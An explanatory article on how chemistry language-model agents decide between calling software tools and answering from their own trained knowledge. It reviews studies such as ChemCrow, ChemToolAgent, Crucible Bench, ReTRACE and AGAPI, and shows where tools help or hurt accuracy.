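# When a chemistry agent should use a tool or its own knowledge, and how instructions affect the choice

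## What does an agent choose between when it is asked a chemistry question?

A chemistry agent is a language model that can run chemistry software while it works on a question. It requests a program, reads the output, and continues until it writes an answer. Researchers call these programs tools. One tool might calculate a molecular weight, and another might send a procedure to a laboratory robot.

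The model can also answer without calling a tool. It learns a good deal of chemistry from training on large amounts of text, and what it can produce from that training alone is called parametric knowledge, after the parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. For most chemistry questions, the agent can therefore either answer from parametric knowledge or call a tool and work from the result. Neither option is always better. The model may miscount atoms if it doesn't use a calculator, but consulting a mediocre predictor may lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

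### Parametric knowledge and SMILES

According to *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024), a model gets its parametric knowledge when developers train it on a large body of unlabelled text, from which it learns patterns, and then tune it on examples so that it follows instructions. Unlike a database, the model has no separate record for each fact. Aspirin appears often in the training text and a compound from a recent patent may never appear, but the model can write equally fluently about both. *From intuition to AI*, a 2023 review of how chemists represent molecules, warned that models often invent structures and systematic names in answers that sound convincing.

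Molecules usually reach the model as text. The most common notation is SMILES (simplified molecular input line entry system), which writes a structure as a single line. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign stands for a double bond, and parentheses enclose a branch. A digit that appears twice marks two atoms that bond to each other to close a ring. SMILES omits most hydrogen atoms, because a reader can infer them from the number of bonds each atom normally forms.

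Before a language model receives this line, software cuts it into fragments called tokens, rather than single letters, and turns each token into an integer. The tokens may not match individual atoms, which is probably part of why counting atoms in a SMILES string is awkward for a language model but trivial for a program.

### The tools and how far to trust them

Exact calculators are the most dependable. The standard one is RDKit, an open-source library that converts a SMILES string into a graph of atoms and bonds and computes properties from the graph. The same string gives the same number every time. The answer can still be wrong if the input is wrong or if the calculator uses a different definition from the one the question intends. Chemists count hydrogen-bond acceptors in more than one way, for example.

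A database such as PubChem, a public collection of compounds, is only as reliable as its entries, and a new molecule has no entry. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, an agent whose history comes below. Its tool for turning names into SMILES tried a supplier's catalogue first, then PubChem, then OPSIN, a program that derives the structure from the systematic name.

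Learned predictors are neural networks trained on known reactions or measured properties. They give a best guess about molecules nobody has tested, and the guess can be wrong even when the agent does everything right. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an agent with 29 tools and had a chemist review its 102 failures on specialised tasks such as predicting reaction products. Over 99% of the errors came from the tools, mainly the neural networks, rather than from the model's reasoning or its choice of tool.

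How good a predictor can be depends a lot on its data, and some chemistry tasks have far more data than others. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for ChemPile, a large collection of chemistry text. Its set for predicting reactions, which comes from the Open Reaction Database, holds about 5.3 billion tokens, while a set from the same database for predicting the yield of a recipe holds 8,372 tokens. All else equal, a product predictor is likely to be more trustworthy than a yield predictor, even if both return their answers in the same confident format.

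Physical simulators compute from the laws of physics instead of from examples, and they become less reliable as the system grows. Alampara and colleagues point out that the Schrödinger equation accounts for almost everything observed about a hydrogen atom, but nobody can model a full packed-bed reactor atom by atom. They also describe "hidden variables" in real experiments, which are unrecorded conditions that affect the outcome, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory's ambient conditions. A simulation can therefore be correct for an idealised molecule and still mispredict the real experiment.

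Web search, a Python interpreter, and ChemCrow's connection to IBM's robotic synthesis platform fit none of these descriptions. The agent has no choice to make about the robot, because parametric knowledge can't synthesize a compound. Otherwise, the choice depends heavily on the tool. Calling RDKit for an atom count replaces the language model's guess with a nearly certain answer. Calling a reaction predictor replaces it with a specialized model's prediction, which is usually more accurate for the reactions that model was built for but can still be wrong.

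### One question, answered both ways

An agent might be asked how many heavy atoms, meaning atoms other than hydrogen, there are in C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br. The first two carbons form a short side chain. The next carbon, marked with a 1, starts a ring of six carbons that closes at the second 1. That makes eight carbons, and the two bromines (Br) bring the total to ten.

A model that counts in prose can make several mistakes. It may treat Br as two symbols and get 12, miss the ring carbon inside the inner parentheses and get 9, or include the six hydrogens that the notation leaves out and get 16. A model that recognises the molecule as a benzene ring with a vinyl group and two bromines can instead add six, two and two. Answering from its own knowledge can therefore work, but it isn't dependable. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested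 six open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, including this one. Reasoning without tools, the models averaged between 46% and 57% correct, where blind guessing would score 25%.

With a tool available, the same question goes through these steps:

1. The application assembles the text the model will read. It combines the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, with the tool descriptions and the user's question.
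2. The tool description tells the model what it can call and how. In the study by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski it lists six tools, among them heavy_atom_count, "the number of non-hydrogen atoms", and explains that a line beginning with CALL will run one.
3. The model starts to write. Either it begins counting, or it writes CALL heavy_atom_count(). This is the whole of the decision. In an ordinary agent no separate component weighs the two routes, and the outcome depends on which text the model finds more likely to come next.
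4. The surrounding program spots the call and runs RDKit. The model itself "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it; it only emits a request.
5. The program appends the result to the text, here as a line that begins with REPORT and gives the number 10.
6. The model reads the longer text and continues, with another call or with its answer.

In the last step, the model writes the final answer, and nothing in the loop forces that answer to agree with the report.

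The study also made calling a tool easier than it often is. Its tools take no arguments, because the program already has the molecule. In ChemCrow, the model has to write the input for each tool. If the model dropped the first two characters of this SMILES string, the rest would still describe a valid molecule, a dibromotoluene, and RDKit would return 9, the correct answer for that molecule.

### Plain-text loops and native interfaces

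The CALL line above belongs to a plain-text loop, in which the model writes text in an agreed format and a program scans that text for calls. The model learns the format from the prompt and need not have seen it in training.

In a native interface, the developer declares the tools in a structured format that the model was trained to use, and the model returns each call as a separate, machine-readable item with a tool name and arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool definitions still end up as text in the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on. The two arrangements are therefore more alike for the model than they look to the programmer.

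A model can choose differently depending on whether it calls tools through a plain-text loop or a native interface. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the call rate, the share of questions on which a model calls a tool at least once, for three open models on the molecule questions. In the plain-text loop, Qwen3-8B averaged 84%, Llama-3.1-8B 89% and Mistral-Small-24B 90%. With the native interface, all three called a tool on every question.

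### Where a developer can influence the choice

Instructions are the most obvious influence on whether an agent calls a tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes how Claude models behave by default. They call a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation, and they respond directly for "stable knowledge" and casual talk. A sentence in the system prompt changes this default. "Always call a tool first before responding" makes the model more likely to call a tool, and an instruction to use its judgment keeps calls less frequent. The guide gives no figures for the size of either effect.

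That default works poorly for chemistry. The number of heavy atoms in a molecule doesn't change, but a model can still get it wrong. The choice depends on whether the model being used can produce the fact reliably, not on whether the fact changes over time.

The tool description is the second place. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, developers should write what the tool does, when to use it and how it behaves. The description in the heavy-atom example only lists the available tools and gives their syntax. It doesn't include the fact that RDKit counts atoms better than the model does, so the model is allowed to call the tools but has no particular reason to.

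Third, the program's own settings can allow, require or forbid tool calls, whatever the prompt says. OpenAI lets developers leave calls optional (the default), require at least one call, require a call to one named function, or switch calls off. Anthropic documents the same four options under slightly different names. Experimenters use these settings, or equivalents in their own code, to ask a model the same question under three conditions: no-tool, always-tool, and self-decided, where the model chooses.

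If a required call can be to any tool, the model may call the wrong one. When asked to count heavy atoms, it could meet the requirement by calling the ring counter. Anthropic enforces the call by starting the model's reply for it, so the model cannot write any explanation first. According to the version of the guide written for Claude Opus 4.8, forced calls also produce an error when the model's extended thinking is on, and Claude Mythos Preview rejects them altogether. In those cases, the only ways left to influence the choice are changing the wording of the instructions and switching tools off.

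Wording can also affect the choice when nobody intended it to. Qwen3-8B was given five phrasings of the request about the molecule above, none of which mentioned tools. It called the tool and answered correctly under four of them, but under the fifth it counted in prose and got the answer wrong.

### From ReAct to ChemCrow and Coscientist

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted Google's PaLM-540B model to alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. The actions were searches of Wikipedia. On a fact-checking test, the model scored 60.9% with the loop and 56.3% when it reasoned without searching. On questions that draw on several articles, it did slightly worse with the loop, scoring 27.4% against 29.4%. In the paper's sample of failures on those questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search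 and none of those with it, but 23% of the failures with search began with a search that returned nothing useful.

So the paper tested two rules for switching between the model's own knowledge and Wikipedia. Under the first, the model answered each question many times and turned to Wikipedia if no answer made up at least half the samples. Under the second, it started with Wikipedia and fell back on its own majority answer if the search had not finished within five or seven steps, depending on the test. The best scores on both tests, 64.6% for fact-checking and 35.1% for the multi-article questions, came from these rules.

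Chemists adopted the loop within months. In April 2023, Bran, Cox and colleagues released the first version of ChemCrow in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of 18 tools. They reasoned that language models struggle with chemistry and cannot reach outside sources, and that expert-built tools would make up for both. GPT-4 at the time could not reliably multiply two five-digit numbers or convert a chemical's systematic name into its structure. ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran them on IBM's robotic platform. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, human graders gave ChemCrow's answers 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 4.79 for GPT-4 alone.

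Those scores are evidence more about tools than about how an agent chooses whether to use them. Bran and colleagues told ChemCrow in every experiment to favour tools over its internal knowledge, because they wanted to show what tools could add.

The same month, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) presented the system that became Coscientist. The journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), describes a GPT-4 planner with four commands: search the web, run Python, consult documentation, and carry out an experiment. Coscientist designed and ran two palladium-catalysed coupling reactions on a liquid-handling robot. The robot's heater-shaker module had come out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the planner could not have recalled the correct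 method name for it. Its first script used a wrong name, and Coscientist corrected the script after looking up the documentation.

A smaller test in the same paper gives the premise less support. The team asked several models for syntheses of seven compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four of them, including aspirin, and was the only system to reach a passing grade for ibuprofen. But for ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, it scored below some models that had no search. Boiko and colleagues suggest that the models may already have known how to make these two compounds because they are so common.

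## On which chemistry tasks does a tool improve the answer?

ChemCrow's developers evaluated it on 14 tasks, most of them about synthesis, and Coscientist's developers used six. Those are too few to tell which kinds of chemistry question benefit from tools. In 2024, Yu and colleagues ran a much broader comparison with ChemToolAgent, an agent with 29 tools, including 16 new ones and improved versions of six from ChemCrow. They ran the agent on GPT-4o and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also had each model answer the same questions without tools.

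### Specialised tasks and exam questions in 2024

The specialised tasks involve operations on particular molecules, such as predicting what a reaction will produce, and each task has 50 questions. The exam questions came from MMLU-Chemistry (high school and college level), SciBench-Chemistry (college calculations) and GPQA-Chemistry (graduate level). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the 14 specialised tasks and on all three exams.

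| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name from SMILES | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Reactants for a given product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Side effects of a drug | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench-Chemistry | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
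| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

With tools, the two models score within two points of each other on the specialised tasks, even where their scores without tools were 10 or 18 points apart. The scores with tools therefore mostly measure how good the tools are. This fits the earlier review of failures, in which over 99% of the errors on these tasks came from the tools. The gains are largest on tasks the model could hardly do alone. Claude's gain on side effects was only three questions out of 50, which could easily be chance.

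A tool also has to fit the task. ChemCrow, running on the same two models, still got only 2% of the systematic names right. On side effects it scored 36% with GPT-4o and 32% with Claude, well below what the models scored without tools. Yu and colleagues attribute this to ChemCrow's smaller and less robust tool set, which had few tools for predicting molecular properties.

Exam scores fell in five of the six comparisons, though one fell by only 0.6 points. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where the questions are calculations and a Python interpreter has an obvious use.

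A chemist also reviewed the wrong answers that the GPT-4o version of the agent gave on MMLU-Chemistry and counted 64 errors. Over 90% were reasoning errors. The agent's overall method was usually sound, but it applied a wrong fact along the way, overlooked something in the question, or picked the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that tools may make such errors more common in two ways. First, the agent must choose tools and interpret their output as well as solve the problem, in a longer and messier context. Second, tool output is sometimes wrong or conflicts with what the model already knows, which confuses the model. They tested neither hypothesis. The agent also had to follow ReAct's cycle of thoughts and actions, so the format could have lowered its accuracy even if the tools did no harm.

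### What newer models do without tools

How much a tool helps depends on how well the model does without it, and models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested models without tools on 816 computer-generated questions about molecules. The questions need a short written answer, so a model can't find it by eliminating options. GPT-4o and two other models that answer without extended reasoning got 3% to 7% right. The reasoning models OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, got 50% to 57%.

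The improvement is clearest on questions about reading a SMILES string. GPT-4o counted the carbon atoms correctly 4% of the time, while o3-mini did so 70% to 92% of the time. GPT-4o scored 11% on counting the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms, and o3-mini scored 89% at its highest reasoning setting. The hardest task of this kind was matching the atoms in two different SMILES strings for the same molecule. GPT-4o never got this right, and o3-mini got it right 52% of the time.

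The reasoning models also wrote 29% to 44% of systematic names correctly, compared with 0% to 2% in the ChemToolAgent study. Part of the increase comes from more lenient marking. Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that OPSIN could convert back into the right structure, whereas Yu and colleagues required an exact match.

These abilities are less stable than a program's. Scores on the shortest-path question dropped substantially when SMILES strings for the same kind of molecule listed the atoms in an unusual order. A program that first converts the string into a graph gives the same answer for either order. Accuracy at matching atoms also fell as the molecules got larger.

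Newer results suggest that models now have more trouble writing structures than recognising them. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without tools. Fifty of its questions isolate a single skill. Reasoning models predicted a named compound's properties correctly about 90% of the time. But across all ten models, accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% at converting a common name to a systematic name, and from 29.4% to 56.6% at converting one to SMILES. According to the paper, ordinary chemistry software is close to perfect on these questions.

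The same weakness shows up in harder problems. On 203 questions that take several steps of reasoning, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%, GPT-5 scored 21.5%, and human experts scored 36.3%. Some questions required a SMILES string as the answer, and models' scores on those questions accounted for about 82% of the variation in their overall scores. A SMILES answer with one misplaced atom earns no marks, which is strict but reasonable, because a chemist who relied on it would order or synthesise the wrong molecule.

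Models make a similar mistake when they work from pictures. In *SupraBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote exactly the right SMILES for 59% of the molecules it saw. The models often got the framework roughly right but some of the connections wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 57%.

Training a small model on chemistry doesn't necessarily enable it to write molecules that meet a given specification. *MolecularIQ* (2026) tested eight chemistry models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on this task. The best score was 16.7%, for specifications about functional groups, and every other score was below 10%.

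Gemini 3 Pro was about a year old when Hu and colleagues published, and newer closed models probably do better. But a tool is still a good choice for turning a chemical name into a structure, because the lookup is quick and nearly perfect, and the rest of the answer often depends on the structure.

### Questions with one exact answer

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TMCS*, compared a model alone with the same model inside a system that gives it chemistry software. GPT-5.4 was off by about one ring on average when it counted rings alone, and made no errors with the system. When it extracted a molecule's scaffold (its rings and the chains linking them), the average similarity to the right answer rose from 0.42 to a perfect 1.00 with the system. Its accuracy at judging whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule rose from 84% to 99%.

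Without the system, Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model, was off by 1.80 rings and had a scaffold similarity of 0.12. With the system, it matched GPT-5.4's scores on all three of these tasks. The system sends questions with a computable answer directly to the software, so the choice of model hardly matters for them.

GPT-5.4 can probably score higher alone than it did here, because Wang and colleagues limited each output to 512 tokens. That leaves little room to reason, and Runcie and colleagues had found that more reasoning improved scores on every task. The system also gives the model worked examples and lets it retry after a failure, so not all of the gain comes from tools.

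In a separate test, a system using Llama-3.3-70B had to modify a molecule so that it dissolves more readily in oil relative to water. The full system succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 86% without tools and 88% without the worked examples, which suggests that the examples helped nearly as much as the tools on this task.

### Research tasks built around software

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crucible Bench, a benchmark meant to test whole pieces of research work, from designing a molecule to analysing the product. It has 1,078 tasks in 12 families, drawn from 18 published datasets. The agent must submit something a program can check, such as a molecule that satisfies a list of constraints, a reaction energy, a protocol for a laboratory robot, or the identity of a compound deduced from its spectra. Most tasks are marked pass or fail, and the overall score is an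 average between 0 and 1.

The agents had 75 specialised tools, including quantum-chemistry programs, a synthesis planner and a robot simulator, as well as a Python interpreter. Liu and colleagues ran 14 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and then ran them again with all tool calls disabled. These are some of the results:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
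| GPT-oss-20b | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.153 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 |

All 14 models at least doubled their scores with tools. This is a much more favourable result for tools than ChemToolAgent's exam scores, and the choice of questions explains a lot of the difference. Liu and colleagues wanted to test whether agents can use chemistry software, so they picked tasks that call for it. In one family, the agent searches for the best reaction conditions by requesting experiments, and it scores zero if it reports conditions it hasn't tested. In another, the grader inspects the output files of a simulation. An agent without tools can't score any points on these two families, which make up 70 of the 1,078 tasks. Many of the other tasks require energies accurate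 to within 1 or 2 kilocalories per mole, which normally takes a quantum-chemistry calculation.

The benchmark is still fair, since chemists do such work with software. But tools could make the same agent's answers worse on a benchmark of exam questions and be indispensable on one made of simulations. An average over many tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether a tool will help with a particular question.

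Models with higher scores also tended to gain more from tools. This is partly because all 14 models scored between 0.129 and 0.242 without tools, so a model that does well with them will almost automatically show a large gain. The much wider spread of scores with tools is more informative. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the lowest score without tools but overtook GPT-oss-120b with them, so skill at using chemistry software seems to be partly separate from knowing chemistry.

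That is the opposite of the ring-counting result, where tools erased the difference between a strong model and a weak one. The likely reason is that computing a reaction energy leaves the model with more to decide. It has to choose a method, set the molecule's charge and spin state, stay within a time budget and notice if the result makes no sense, whereas in ring counting it only has to pass on a number. Agents on Crucible Bench often submitted chemically invalid results after their tools had run without error.

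Large differences between models also appear on more routine tasks. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave several models tools and tested them on six kinds of chemistry task. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 90.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 on 70.6% and GLM-5.1 on 32.8%. On converting between names and structures, Claude Opus 4.7 got 88.2% and GPT-5.5 got 56.9%. Because all the models had tools, these scores don't show how much the tools helped, but they do show that having tools doesn't guarantee a right answer.

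Even the best agents did badly on some Crucible tasks when they had every tool available. At predicting reaction yields, the best model did no better than a program that always guesses the same number, which is unsurprising given how little yield data there is to learn from. Scores for planning a synthesis were also low, at most 0.31, partly because the grader gave credit only if the agent's proposals included the route in the original patent, even though a molecule usually has more than one workable route.

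### Planning a synthesis

*ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judged synthesis routes by whether the chemistry would work. Its agent does retrosynthesis, in which it starts from a target molecule and works backwards, one reaction at a time, until a chemist can buy every ingredient. At each step, several single-step predictors suggest molecules that could react to give the current one. The language model chooses among the suggestions, assembles a route, receives a score for it, and can go back and try something else.

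An audit then checks the finished route. A program checks for structural errors, and a language model looks for a reason each step would fail. A chemist who reviewed 59 of the routes agreed with the audit on 57. This is encouraging, but the routes covered only six target molecules and the chemist knew the audit's verdicts.

Xie and colleagues tested which tools mattered by removing one group at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard set of 190 targets. Removing the single-step predictors lowered performance the most. The share of targets whose top-ranked route passed the audit fell from 70.4% to 42.3%, a drop of 28 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 37). This comparison excludes one target because of a faulty record.

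The drop was smaller, from 87.8% to 77.8%, when success on any of the agent's ten best routes counted. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently knows enough chemistry to find a workable route for most targets on its own if it gets several attempts. The predictors help most when the chemist looks only at the first route.

Removing the tools that analyse molecular structure lowered the scores by 3 to 10 points, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8 may read structures well enough without the tools, or ReTRACE may have compensated for their absence by screening the predictors' suggestions with ordinary code before the model sees them. The 190 targets are also too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

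Retro\*, a conventional search program that uses no language model, produced a passing route for 73.7% of the targets. Claude Opus 4.8's first route passed for slightly fewer, even with all of ReTRACE's tools. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.9% with the same tools. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat the removal test with Astra, so it isn't clear how much the strongest model still depends on the predictors.

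There is one indirect comparison, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older OpenAI model. It passed on 65.8% of targets inside ReTRACE and on 32.1% when it wrote routes directly in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose agent. The two set-ups had different computing budgets and gave the model different feedback, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the predictors.

### Dedicated tools and the agent's own code

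An agent that can run Python can try to write its own tools instead of relying on specialised ones. In *El Agente Estructural*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that edits molecules in three dimensions. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, normally has dedicated tools for jobs such as swapping one group of atoms for another or attaching a molecule to a metal. The team compared this setup with one that had only Python and general-purpose chemistry libraries, including RDKit. They ran each version of a task five times.

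The first task was to replace four specific hydrogen atoms on a cobalt porphyrin, a flat ring-shaped molecule with a cobalt atom in the middle. With each of two phrasings of the request, the agent chose the wrong atoms in one run out of five when it wrote its own code instead of using the tools. It also took longer without the tools, averaging 92 seconds instead of 15 with one phrasing and 66 instead of 41 with the other.

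The next job, attaching small molecules to a cobalt complex, took about the same time either way. The self-written code attached the right molecules to the right atom, but the shapes were often wrong. In all five runs, for example, it placed a water molecule with its oxygen, its two hydrogens and the cobalt in one plane. Quantum-chemical calculations showed that this flat arrangement isn't stable. Checking only which atoms are bonded to which would have missed the problem.

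The hardest task was to build a guess for a transition state, the high-energy arrangement that molecules pass through as they react. Chemists refine such a guess with a quantum-chemical calculation, which can fail if the guess is poor. The agent's own code often produced overlapping atoms and disconnected fragments, even in the starting molecule. So Choi and colleagues gave it a correct starting structure and asked only for the transition-state guess. All five calculations still failed, whereas all five succeeded when the agent used the dedicated tools.

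This is a small test of one model by the people who built the tools, and a model that writes better code than GPT-5.4 might close some of the gap. Still, it suggests that being able to run Python is not the same as having the right tool. A good tool has decisions built in, such as how a water molecule should sit on a metal atom, that the agent would otherwise have to get right every time.

The dedicated tools couldn't help when the agent misunderstood the question. In one task, the agent had to work out a reaction from a drawing and construct the transition states. With every tool available, GPT-5.4 got this completely right in only one of five runs. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all five runs of an easier version that required only the starting molecules and the products. It kept reading a six-membered ring in the drawing as a five-membered one, so the tools built the wrong molecule.

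### Tools as a check on reasoning

*Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), an essay by someone who develops simulation software at Rowan, argues that agents should keep using tools even if models become good enough to answer most chemistry questions alone. The author admits to being biased and has a business interest in this conclusion, since other companies build their agents on Rowan's software.

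The essay's main point here is that a tool gives the agent something outside its own reasoning to check against. An agent may be convinced that a molecule fits into a particular site on a protein. The result from a docking program, which tries to place the molecule in the site, can contradict that belief and is reproducible. The author concedes that docking is bad at predicting how strongly a molecule binds, but it is fairly good at detecting that a molecule is too big to fit, which is enough to stop some bad ideas before they reach the laboratory. Tool calls also leave a record, so a scientist can later see what the agent tested before it made a decision.

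The Rowan essay applies the argument even where the model is already as accurate as the software. Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra to identify molecules, and Kamber (2026), in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 against two standard commercial programs. Kamber works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. According to the essay, Claude predicted signal positions about as accurately as the programs, or better. The essay still favors a dedicated predictor because it is faster, cheaper to run, and easier to improve with new data. The model could then concentrate on working out which structure explains the spectrum.

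The ReTRACE experiments offer some independent support for using tools as a check. One of the tool groups that Xie and colleagues removed was the route scorer, which only rates the routes the agent has assembled. Without it, the top-ranked route passed the audit 18 points less often, but the chance that at least one of the ten best routes passed barely changed. So the scorer mainly helped the agent recognise which of the routes it had found was good.

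Checks also work better in combination. The audit rejected 28.6% of the reaction steps that only one predictor had proposed, but less than 2% of those that two had proposed.

A dedicated tool can make an agent's results reproducible. In the molecule-editing experiments, El Agente Estructural used one to build a set of metal complexes and produced identical structures in all five runs. But a reproducible tool can also make the same questionable choice every time. When the task was to attach a second molecule to a bowl-shaped lead complex, the attachment tool always put it on the same side as the first, because its rules select the least crowded spot. The agent moved the molecule to the opposite side in two of the five runs and accepted the tool's placement in the other three.

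## When is the model's own answer better than the tool's?

A model's answer can be better than its tool's when the model remembers a measured value and the tool returns a less accurate calculation. *AGAPI-Agents* (Lee, Ely and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases of this with AGAPI, an agent for crystalline materials that runs on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Much of AGAPI's extra error comes from the numbers in its database, whereas ChemToolAgent lost marks on exam questions mainly through faulty reasoning.

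That database, JARVIS-DFT, holds properties calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for working out how electrons behave in a material. DFT comes in many versions, called functionals, which can give quite different values for the same crystal.

Lee and colleagues asked for five properties, with tools and without, and compared the answers with experimental values:

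| Property | Materials | Average error with tools, compared with no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Dielectric constant | 32 | 46% lower |
| Bulk modulus | 45 | 27% lower |
| Band gap | 55 | 40% higher |
| Solar efficiency limit | 28 | 63% higher |
| Superconducting temperature | 38 | more than five times as high |

Even without tools, the model estimated bulk moduli, which measure resistance to compression, fairly well. Tools reduced its average error from 7.88 to 5.73 gigapascals. But its estimates of dielectric constants, which describe how strongly a material weakens an electric field inside it, barely tracked the measured values without tools. Tools cut that average error from 2.88 to 1.54.

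GPT-OSS-20B did better from memory than with the tool on three properties of materials. These were the band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current; the theoretical maximum efficiency of a solar cell made from the material; and the superconducting temperature, below which a superconductor loses its electrical resistance.

### Splitting the error in two

When an agent with a database gives a wrong answer, the database entry may be wrong, or the agent may have reported something other than the entry. To distinguish these causes, Lee and colleagues compared the agent's answer, the database entry and the experimental measurement for each material.

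$$V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{exp}} = (V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{db}}) + (V_{\text{db}} - V_{\text{exp}})$$

The first bracket is what the agent changed after it retrieved the entry. The second is the error already in the database.

The database lists the superconducting temperature of magnesium diboride (MgB₂) as 32.7 K, but the experimental value is about 39 K. If the agent copies the entry, the first bracket is zero and the second is −6.3 K, so the answer is 6.3 K too low. If the agent retrieves 32.7 K but writes 39 K from memory, the brackets are +6.3 K and −6.3 K. They cancel, so the answer is right even though the agent disregarded its tool.

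For band gaps, the agent copied the database exactly on all 53 materials that had an entry, so its average error of about 0.5 electronvolts (eV) came entirely from the database. The same was true of bulk modulus for the 21 materials the team could check, out of 45 in the test.

The database's error depends heavily on the functional. Against experiment, band gaps from the OptB88vdW functional were off by 1.42 eV on average, those from MBJ by 0.48 eV, and those from HSE06 by 0.27 eV. AGAPI retrieved the MBJ values. The 40% figure in the table implies that the model's error from memory was about 0.35 eV, so its answers were more accurate than the MBJ values but might be less accurate than HSE06 values. Only six materials had an HSE06 value, which is too few to confirm that second comparison.

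The solar efficiency limit depends on the band gap and on how the material absorbs light, so errors in calculating those carry over to it. But the dielectric constant is also calculated, and the tools helped there because the model had little to remember. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tested 25 models, also found a difference between band gaps and dielectric constants. The models' internal layers contained more information about band gaps than their written answers did, and this effect was weaker for dielectric constants.

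### When the agent changes the retrieved value

AGAPI did not always copy superconducting temperatures from the database. On the 13 materials the team could analyse, the database was off by 3.38 K on average, the agent's answers differed from the database by 3.56 K, and the agent was off by 5.77 K. The agent's average error is less than the sum of the other two averages because, on some materials, the database's error and the agent's departure from the database partly cancel, as they would for MgB₂.

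Lee and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes replaced the retrieved value with one it remembered. Textbooks, review articles and Wikipedia all give the critical temperatures of famous superconductors, so training may have made "39 K" a very likely continuation after a question about MgB₂, even with the database value in the agent's context. This is plausible, but the comparison only shows that the number changed. The agent could also have used the entry for a different crystal form, for example.

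Lee and colleagues point out that the remembered value for a famous superconductor is often closer to experiment than the DFT estimate. But the agent's error on these 13 materials was 5.77 K, and it would have been 3.38 K if the agent had copied the database value every time. On the full set of 38 materials, the same model did far better without tools than with them. The agent with both sources therefore seems to have done worse than either source alone, although the two comparisons cover different numbers of materials.

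### Materials the model cannot remember

The same team also tested structures that are unlikely to appear in any training text. One set had 57 crystals with defects, such as a missing atom or a foreign one, in familiar hosts like silicon and table salt. The other had 60 hypothetical compositions, made by replacing one element throughout a known crystal. The average band-gap error for the crystals with defects was 1.86 eV without tools and 0.001 eV with them. For the hypothetical compositions, it was 1.25 eV without tools and 0.003 eV with them.

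The near-zero errors show that the agent passed on the tool's predictions correctly, not that those predictions were right. The tool was ALIGNN, a neural network that predicts properties from a crystal's structure, and the reference values also came from ALIGNN. The errors without tools were measured against the same reference, so they include ALIGNN's own mistakes. The pattern in the model's guesses is better evidence. They clustered around the textbook band gap of the host material, regardless of how the team had changed the structure.

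The choice of reference values matters in other studies too. In *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026), retrieving evidence cut a model's average error on bulk modulus from 42.0 to 18.0, but its error on band gap only from 1.02 to 0.86. The band-gap task asked for the value calculated with the MBJ functional. A model that correctly remembered the measured gap would score worse on that task but better on AGAPI's. One has to know whether the user wants a measurement or a particular calculation before deciding which source is better.

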